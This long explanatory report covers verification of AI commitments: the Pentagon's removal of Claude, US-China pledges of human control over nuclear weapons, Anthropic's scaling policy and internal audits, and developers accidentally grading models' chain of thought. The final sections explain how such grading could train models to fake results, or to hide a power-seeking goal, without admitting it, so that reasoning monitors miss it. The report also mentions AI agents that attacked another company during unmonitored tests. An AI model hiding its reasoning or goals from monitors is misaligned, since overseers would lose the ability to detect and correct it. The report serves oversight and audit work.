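In March Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors about the order for a report that Military Times carried. Some did not want to obey it. An IT contractor said that career IT staff "hate this move" because they had only just got operators comfortable with AI. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. But one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

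Others would have struggled to remove Claude quickly even if they had wanted to. Michael himself said it was not like Outlook, "where you could delete it from your desktop". Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Any replacement also needed certification for military use, which Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated could take 12 to 18 months.

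Each of the two causes can make the other worse. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Every new workflow added to what they would have to replace. The department could have told its teams to build nothing new on Claude after 27 February. That would have taken much less work than removing what they already had, and an inspector could have checked compliance from the workflows' creation dates.

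The leaders also gave their staff reasons to expect a reversal. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Claude, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Perhaps the leaders never fully meant the order, or perhaps they meant it but put the war with Iran first, which a six-month phase-out allowed.

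An investigator could start to separate unwillingness from dependence with four dates for each use of Claude. O is the date of the order, A is when the unit applied for approval of a replacement, R is when it received approval, and S is when it last used Claude. The total delay is

S − O = (A − O) + (R − A) + (S − R).

In an invented example, a unit is ordered to stop using Claude on 27 February, applies for certification on 1 May, receives approval on 1 July and last uses Claude on 1 October. The unit waited 63 days to apply and 61 days for approval, then kept using Claude for another 92 days. Certification explains only the 61 days. The other 155 days might include deliberate delay, but the unit may also have needed time to choose a replacement, rebuild its workflows and train its staff. An investigator can use the dates to decide which periods to ask about, but can't prove intent from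 them.

The phase-out took 220 days, or a little over seven months, which is far less than Saunders estimated. Palantir may have been able to swap the model inside Maven without recertifying the entire platform, which would have made the work faster. The department may also have hurried the approvals, in which case the new models might have gone into service with less testing than usual. Or the department may not have removed everything.

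### Checking that the Pentagon has stopped

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. He did not say what the 90% measured. If the department had replaced the 900 smallest of a thousand uses of Claude, it could truthfully report 90% even if the remaining hundred accounted for most of the work done with Claude.

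The BBC's sources, however, said the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran in the week before the declaration. They also said Claude was embedded in Maven, but the BBC's report does not make clear whether that was still true that week. If it was, Michael's statement about Maven was wrong or at least incomplete. Palantir might have moved Maven's main functions while some units kept their own workflows that still called Claude.

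The department said on 5 October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes the same sentence from a department spokesperson, so both reports rely on the same assurance. Neither report describes any evidence for it, or says when the department last used the products or whether contractors had also stopped.

To support the statement, the department would first need an inventory of every use it had to remove. It began gathering this information before the order. In late February it asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude and planned to ask other large contractors, according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*. It later ordered contractors to report their reliance and asked them to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. But Mondaq advises contractors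 that they have no duty to remove the products or certify anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. A small subcontractor that never got a letter could still be using Claude without having disobeyed an instruction. The inventory should therefore record who received an instruction, and when.

It would also need a rule about software that Claude helped to write. Trade associations told the California court that what their members sell to the government includes work produced with Anthropic's help. That code remains after the department removes the model. The department could reasonably decide that running the code does not count as using an Anthropic product, but it should state this explicitly.

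The next piece of evidence would be dated records showing that the government had revoked the keys and accounts that let Maven and other software send requests to Claude. An inspector could then send a harmless request from every network and confirm that it fails. On a classified network, though, the model runs on machines operated for the government, and an administrator could issue a new key a day later. Deleting the copies of the model and having each hosting company sign for the deletion would be more convincing. Remote attestation could show what a particular server had loaded, but not whether somebody had left a server off the list of those to be checked.

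Logs from Palantir and the cloud companies would be better evidence still. If they recorded every request, an inspector could use a daily count by system to see when Maven stopped calling Claude and whether the total had reached zero by 5 October. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, which gives it a reason to report success, so the inspector should compare its count with the cloud companies' records.

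Anthropic can do little to confirm that the military has stopped using Claude. In a statement after the designation, it promised to supply its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. It would know when the invoices and requests for help ended, but it can't see the classified copies. For the same reason, it couldn't confirm that the military was respecting Anthropic's two limits.

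Most of these records are classified or belong to contractors, so outsiders will not be able to read them. The department's inspector general or cleared staff of a congressional committee could examine them and publish a few figures, such as the number of uses found, the date of the last request and the number of exceptions still in force.

Even a thorough inspection of the department's systems could miss some use of Claude. One US official told Vincent that he pays for Claude himself and at home can do in 20 minutes what would take him four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether he uses Claude for government work.

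## State promises of human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. An American inspector general can ask for the Pentagon's records on Claude, but neither the United States nor China can send an inspector into the other's nuclear command posts, so each has to judge the other's promise from outside.

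### What the two presidents agreed

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states in one sentence that the two leaders agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had seemed about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. So the promise probably required no immediate change from either side.

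The joint sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out the systems that detect an attack, suggest targets or draft the president's options, and it doesn't define human control. A separate sentence on military AI in general refers only to the need for prudence and responsibility. The United States had gone further alone in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. "Informing" would cover early warning and the list of options. The public accounts include no explanation for the narrower joint sentence and no plan for checking it.

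### What the 2026 talks added

Xi and Donald Trump agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match closely, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or human control.

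The channel could still matter in a nuclear crisis. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. But someone must first recognise the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If they had attacked a Chinese company, an American official answering the phone that week could not have explained what was happening. Before the next summit, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking how the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times'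 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the third might require only that a general approve the campaign.

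VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

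Bessent has therefore loosely reaffirmed the 2024 promise, though only orally. His wording covers a nuclear strike, which is a major military action, but a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. None of the texts published after the 2026 summits appears to repeat the sentence from Lima.

It is also unclear whether anyone has passed the promise down to the armed forces. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, neither of whom commands nuclear forces, led the first round. The two militaries hold separate crisis talks, most recently on 2 and 3 November, but the Chinese defence ministry's description of those talks, in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), does not mention AI. An order from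 each defence ministry to its nuclear forces would be better evidence than another summit statement, but neither side is likely to show the other its order.

### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

American history gives a good reason to ask for the order. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who wanted to give the NATO commander some authority over nuclear weapons. Johnson assured an audience in Seattle that only the president could decide to release nuclear weapons. Documents declassified decades later show that senior commanders already had permission to use them in some circumstances without asking him first.

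Dwight Eisenhower approved an authorisation in May 1957 for commanders to use nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1959 they had detailed instructions for applying it. Broadly, it covered an attack so sudden that a commander could not get a decision in time from the president or anyone entitled to act for him. Eisenhower approved it because a surprise attack on Washington might kill the president or cut his communications, and an enemy who expected that to paralyse American forces would have more reason to try it. He kept the arrangement secret.

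John F. Kennedy inherited instructions that authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. In January 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left the instructions in force, and so did Johnson. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that, if he were killed or could not be found during an attack, the plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or an accident. Johnson narrowed the plans. The public record doesn't make clear when the last advance authorisation ended.

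The authority may also have spread further than Eisenhower intended. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the US government before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific had passed similar authority to officers below him. Radio contact between the admiral's headquarters in Hawaii and the western Pacific often failed, so those officers could easily have been cut off from him. If Ellsberg was right, the president could not tell from the orders he had signed who was able to start a nuclear war.

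Johnson could have defended his statement on a technicality, because a standing order is a presidential decision. The 2024 promise has the same weakness. In peacetime, a leader might approve a rule letting software launch a retaliatory strike once certain sensors detected nuclear explosions. The government could then claim that it had kept its promise, because a human had made the decision, perhaps years earlier. To rule this out, the promise would have to require a person to decide at the time, with current information and a real opportunity to refuse.

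### The locks and their codes

Commanders of nuclear forces want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These goals conflict, because advance authorisation helps with the first but weakens the second. A *permissive action link*, a coded lock built into a weapon that blocks the arming circuit until somebody enters the right code, helps prevent unauthorised use but makes the weapon less certain to work when ordered.

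The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe. Soldiers who seized a locked weapon, or a commander who decided to act alone, could not readily have detonated it.

Early locks had codes of about four digits, which offers limited protection against a patient thief. At ten seconds a try, someone could test all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours. Later designs used longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and, say, ten attempts, the chance of guessing correctly is

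10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The lock gives control of the weapon to whoever holds the code. If the president's headquarters releases the code only with a launch order, the lock enforces central control. If the local commander keeps a copy in his safe, the lock still protects the weapon from thieves, but it doesn't stop him from using the weapon without an order.

The best-known dispute about such codes concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. Its lock was part of the launch system rather than the warhead, so it was not strictly a permissive action link, but it served the same purpose. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, gave his account in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had pressed for the locks. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command, which ran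 the missiles, worried that codes would delay a launch and set them all to eight zeros. Launch crews had to confirm, as a step on their checklist, that the panel showed only zeros. Blair wrote that this continued until 1977, and that McNamara was outraged when Blair told him in 2004.

In a 2014 reply to questions from Congress, the Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile.

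Blair and the Air Force could both be telling the truth if the row of zeros was the resting position of a lock that nobody had switched on, rather than the working code. The Air Force could then correctly deny that zeros had ever enabled a missile, and Blair would still be right that the lock added no protection. The crews' technical manuals and the records of code changes from those years could show which it was. Blair's account is firsthand, since he used the checklist, while the Air Force had better access to the files and an obvious interest in the answer.

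If Blair was right, McNamara's subordinates defeated his order while appearing to carry it out. A Soviet observer could not have detected this, and by Blair's account McNamara himself did not learn of it for nearly four decades.

### Who chooses what the human sees

A lock can stop an unauthorised launch, but not one that a president authorises because of bad information. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Officers must first confirm the warning, and sending an order also takes time, so a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. That is too short for anyone to look at raw data from satellites and radars. Staff and their software determine which signals count as a threat, how confidently the warning is stated, and which responses are listed first.

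Suppose a system ranks 20 possible responses and displays the top three, all of them strikes. Waiting for confirmation ranked fourth. The president picks one of the strikes and orders it. A human made the decision, as the 2024 sentence requires, but the software had already removed the option that might have prevented a mistake.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also said that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than an opponent. No public evidence shows that China or the United States lets AI rank nuclear options, but the 2024 promise would not forbid it. The Pentagon has used Claude for the same kind of work at a lower level, to help identify possible targets.

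A false alarm in 1979 illustrates why real control needs an independent source of information. On 9 November, a simulation of a massive Soviet attack got onto the live computers of the US warning system. Officers bypassed the faulty computers by contacting the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected missiles, and concluded that the alarm was false. This check would have been harder if one AI system had combined all the sensor data before anyone saw it.

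A government could measure whether its officers are really judging a system's recommendations, but the rate at which they accept them is a poor measure. Suppose an exercise includes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them deliberately wrong. Careful officers who reject 45 of the wrong ones and accept everything else have an acceptance rate of 95.5%. Careless officers who reject only five have a rate of 99.5%. The rates differ by just four percentage points, even though the careful officers caught 90% of the errors and the careless ones 10%. To measure the share of errors caught, the people running the exercise have to plant the errors themselves. They also have to test for options that the system leaves out, because an officer can't reject something that never appears on the screen.

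### What another state could observe

China can read American policy documents, budgets and many contracts, which sometimes show that the Pentagon is buying new command software. The United States gets much less such information from China. Both countries can use satellites to count missile silos and bombers and to see some changes in readiness. They can also watch missile tests and intercept some communications during exercises.

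None of this shows other governments whether a standing order lets a commander or a program act without the president, who holds the codes. They also can't see what the software displays or whether an officer ever rejects its advice. Spies may sometimes find out, but a government can't rely on that when planning a treaty.

Inviting the other side to inspect these controls would help only a little. American officers could show Chinese visitors a lock on a dummy weapon and let them try to open it. The visitors would learn that the lock works, but not which weapons have one or who keeps the codes. A tour of a command post would show them its equipment, but staff could change the settings after they left. Either government also has good reason to refuse a closer look at its warning software, since an enemy who understands how the software filters signals could learn to fool it.

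### What the Oxford study found

In 2025, the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, in which Harack, Trager and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verifying other kinds of AI agreement. They examine agreements to share knowledge, share resources, pool resources, prepare for emergencies and regulate AI. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because a joint institution gives its members information as it works. States cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but the researchers think they could after about five years of serious effort.

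The researchers reached this conclusion after making four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors cannot look only at the biggest sites. They also assumed that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computing power much more capable, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may need to govern even that work in detail. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But the forecast depends on governments paying for the equipment and agreeing to install it, which may be the most doubtful condition.

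Under one such scheme, states would install special-purpose hardware in their data centres to check what the AI chips are doing. They would also build a data centre that each side has inspected and trusts, and use it to analyse sensitive information without revealing it. A state might then learn that a rival's computing had stayed within an agreed limit, without seeing the rival's models or data.

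The researchers are optimistic about verification, with the main exception of detailed regulation of mobile devices that use AI for sensitive purposes, such as weapons. They rate verification of such rules as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. A command post is at least as secret as a drone, though it does not move like one, so the political objection applies to it just as strongly.

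### Why data centres reveal little about a command post

Training a large model takes a lot of hardware, but running one can take very little. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 70 gigabytes and runs on a single server that might draw ten kilowatts, one ten-thousandth of what a 100-megawatt data centre draws. An inspector tracking electricity use or chip deliveries would notice the data centre but miss the server. A state could also train the model under full international monitoring, then copy it to a disk and carry it into a bunker. Software that ranks a president's options might not even need AI chips, since it could be a simple program with fixed rules.

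Remote attestation could in principle identify the program on that server. The state would first have to declare the server, and the rival would have to trust the server's hardware. Even then, attestation would not show whether the duty officer had time to question a warning, or whether a secret order allowed him to act before anyone reached the president.

Older arms control agreements mostly avoided this problem by regulating objects rather than decision-making. Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, counted missiles, watched factory gates and confirmed that both sides had destroyed what they had promised to.

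The United States and China could similarly support human control by promising to store some warheads away from their missiles. Inspectors could check at least some sites, and crews would need hours to make those weapons ready, which would give leaders more time to question a warning. But the two countries would no longer be able to fire those missiles within minutes, and China appears to be moving in the opposite direction. The Pentagon has estimated that China will probably keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, according to Asia Financial.

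## Checks inside the company: Anthropic's scaling policy and the rule against grading reasoning

A company can inspect its own conduct much more closely than one state can inspect another's. Its staff can read training logs, question engineers and look up who approved what. Whether the leadership or the public hears the results depends on who inspects and whom they answer to.

Large organisations usually divide control among three groups, which auditors call the *three lines*. The team that runs a system has to run it safely. A separate risk function writes the rules, advises the team and watches for breaches, but it is part of management. *Internal audit* checks the rest of the organisation and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. Under this arrangement, in OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack, the team running ExploitGym would have attached monitors to its runs.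 The risk function would have required monitors on every dangerous test and looked for runs without them. Internal audit would have told the board if either group had failed.

This arrangement is useful even if everyone is honest. A team that has never heard of a rule won't report itself for breaking it, and a risk manager who believes his rule is working has little reason to look for exceptions.

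### An audit unit for an AI developer

Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues set out how an AI developer could build an internal audit unit. They found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers, as organisations, followed their own safety frameworks. Developers mostly hired outside firms to test particular models. The paper's examples of these firms include Irregular, whose tests went wrong the following year because nobody had isolated the test machines.

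The unit could audit a model, the systems around it or the company's governance. In a model audit, it would check whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do and whether its filters withstand attack. This gives the most direct information about danger, but the results go out of date quickly, the work needs scarce specialists, and it can delay a release. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. A governance audit covers who may approve or halt a release and whether warnings reach them. It costs the least, and its findings stay valid longest.

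The recent failures suggest starting audits with the systems. An auditor who spent a month measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability could have missed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on its hacking tests.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with a chief audit executive employed by the company and outside specialists hired for particular jobs. The executive proposes which risks to examine and the board approves the plan. Auditors might need organisation charts, incident records, staff interviews, logs or code. More technical access improves their conclusions but creates more ways for secrets to leak. The company could limit this risk by giving auditors different levels of access, setting time limits on it, or having them work in a *clean room*, a controlled environment for handling sensitive material.

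The paper also cites an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. A unit that audited everything once a year would find about three new models each time, so Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing some things more often than others.

They acknowledge that audits could slow development and that in-house auditors may not seem independent. They also cite Jonas Schuett's earlier warning that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Reporting to the board does little good if the board defers to the chief executive. Internal audit reports also normally stay inside the company, so outsiders benefit only if the board acts on them or publishes something.

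### One officer with many duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the company's safety framework for catastrophic risks. It makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets unclear passages, and receives reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive together make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body created to choose some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks.

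An officer who approves a release and then receives a complaint about it is judging her own decision. Anthropic has partly addressed this conflict of interest. Staff can raise a suspected breach anonymously, and can send the complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who complained, in addition to any protection the law gives. Since February 2026 employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure whether a rule applies to them.

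The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including those that the investigation didn't substantiate. Even when Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, the policy only says that it "may" notify the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether there were any complaints in a given quarter, or how many.

Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews and, roughly once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy does not specify who carries out the internal review or whether that person answers to the board, so it may not amount to internal audit. Because the outside reviewer checks only procedure, they could confirm that the right people approved a risk report but not that the risk was low.

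A simpler check may deter false statements better. Anthropic shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that a report doesn't match their own work. Before July 2026, it had promised to show the reports to all staff with regular clearance. It limited access further because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

### Four shortfalls in 2024

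Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page four shortfalls from the policy's first year, which it disclosed in October 2024. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It replaced some autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the policy's wording arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing first. In one domain, the company did not design its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to give warning while models were still well short of a dangerous level.

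Anthropic considered that all four posed minimal risk, and none of them looks like disobedience. The company had promised a safety margin that nobody knew how to keep, because it had no technique for predicting the margin with confidence. The weak tests are more worrying than the three-day delay, because if a test underestimates a model, staff can follow every later step of the policy correctly and still reach the wrong decision.

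Anthropic dealt with three of the four by changing the policy's text. The new version allowed six months between evaluations instead of three, cleared up the ambiguity about the autonomy tests and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. These changes may all have been improvements, but they also allowed staff to do the same things as before without breaking the policy.

### Breaking a rule and rewriting it

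If leaders rewrite a rule before a team does something the old version prohibited, the team has not broken the rule. Internal auditors will not usually catch the change, because they compare what people did with the current text.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 version the policy's most significant update yet. In that version, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Firstpost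 reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no developer's safety pledge is worth much. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more, and it did announce the rewrite openly. Its argument about competitors is serious, but it also had competitors in 2023, when it first made the pledge, and a promise to stop is mainly useful when stopping would hurt the company. The leaders may have meant the pledge at the time and changed their minds later, but the result for anyone who had relied on it was much the same as if they had not meant it.

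Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind. In the other, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Both situations depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies' unreleased models, and it admits that it will often know too little to tell whether either situation applies. An outsider could hardly ever prove that Anthropic had enough evidence and ignored it.

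In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause for other reasons, and it has since done so. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step rather than a response to an incident. Without the pledge, though, critics would have had a harder time calling it a breach if Anthropic had kept training in November.

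On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats that its stricter security standard had to cover. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not much affect the risk. That argument may be right, and people tend to find problems in a rule when they are about to apply it, but that is also when they have the strongest reason to weaken it.

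Anthropic makes such changes fairly easy to spot. It publishes dated old versions of the policy and a log of changes. It also grades itself on a set of public goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and archives the old ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, shows that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways round its own filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Readers can see that Anthropic claimed to have met the goal rather than just deleting it, though Anthropic made the assessment itself.

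Anthropic may publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect. A notice period of, say, 60 days before any change that weakens a rule would give staff and outsiders time to object while the old rule still applied.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

One of the policy's most important thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because of AI, with still faster progress likely to follow.

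Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold, and the two gains multiply:

normal pace: 3 × 3 = 9,

double pace: 9² = 81.

The result is hard to measure precisely enough to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version, and Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that it calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures there. In the policy's example, that would be 9^1.97, or about 76, compared with 81 for a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the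 models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That range is wide enough that an officer could have decided either way, whether acting honestly or looking for an excuse.

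Anthropic also revised the definition in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. The July revision made clear that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found hard to define.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report covers a single model and the filing covers the company's direction. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom.

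The difference could matter for outside review. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic crossed the threshold through its pace of research, the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide, under the policy, whether any particular model counts.

### Keeping graders away from the model's reasoning

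Developers can also break a rule without noticing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a *grader* scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another language model, and developers generally try not to show it the chain of thought of the model being trained. If a model writes that it is going to fake a test result and loses points for the admission, training may teach it to fake the result without admitting it. Monitors that read the reasoning would then miss the cheating.

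Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally exposed models' reasoning to grading during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed through the training of at least one model and into the training of another. An earlier, separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process when it noticed that earlier error.

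The reasoning of a still earlier model, Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. That was a failure of instruction, since a team can't follow a rule its leaders haven't made. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's case for safety did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority.

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, citing how openly its o3 model wrote about intending to misbehave. OpenAI then found that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its recent models too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research may have been right about o3, but what o3 wrote was poor evidence of how OpenAI was training later models.

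OpenAI investigated whether the error had done any harm and showed Redwood Research a draft of its analysis. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the error probably did no harm. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the models did about as well as before on a test of how much a monitor can learn from their reasoning. The reviewer estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

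The rest of his concern is about rare effects. Suppose the model mentioned a hidden goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. The share of all attempts involved would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 1.5 in every 100,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip.) But if the whole training run came to ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses it might have, that would still be 150 million tokens of training not to mention the goal. He thinks it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the error taught the models to hide something of this kind. OpenAI's staff told him that his scenario was improbable but could not share their reasons, and the amount of training is a commercial secret. He writes that a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively would not find the public case convincing.

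### Why a scan works better than asking

OpenAI found its error by building a system that automatically detects this kind of training and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research does not report how Anthropic found its errors, but says that reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received would take little effort and would probably have caught the largest one. The table shows how well this check would work for each error, assuming the reader recognises any fault she sees.

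| Model | Share of training affected | Chance that 100 samples include a faulty one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6 (earlier error) | under 0.01% | under 1% | about 30,000 or more |

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of weeks. For rare errors, it suggests an automated test that can run at scale, which changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt and scores the attempt again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader has access to the reasoning.

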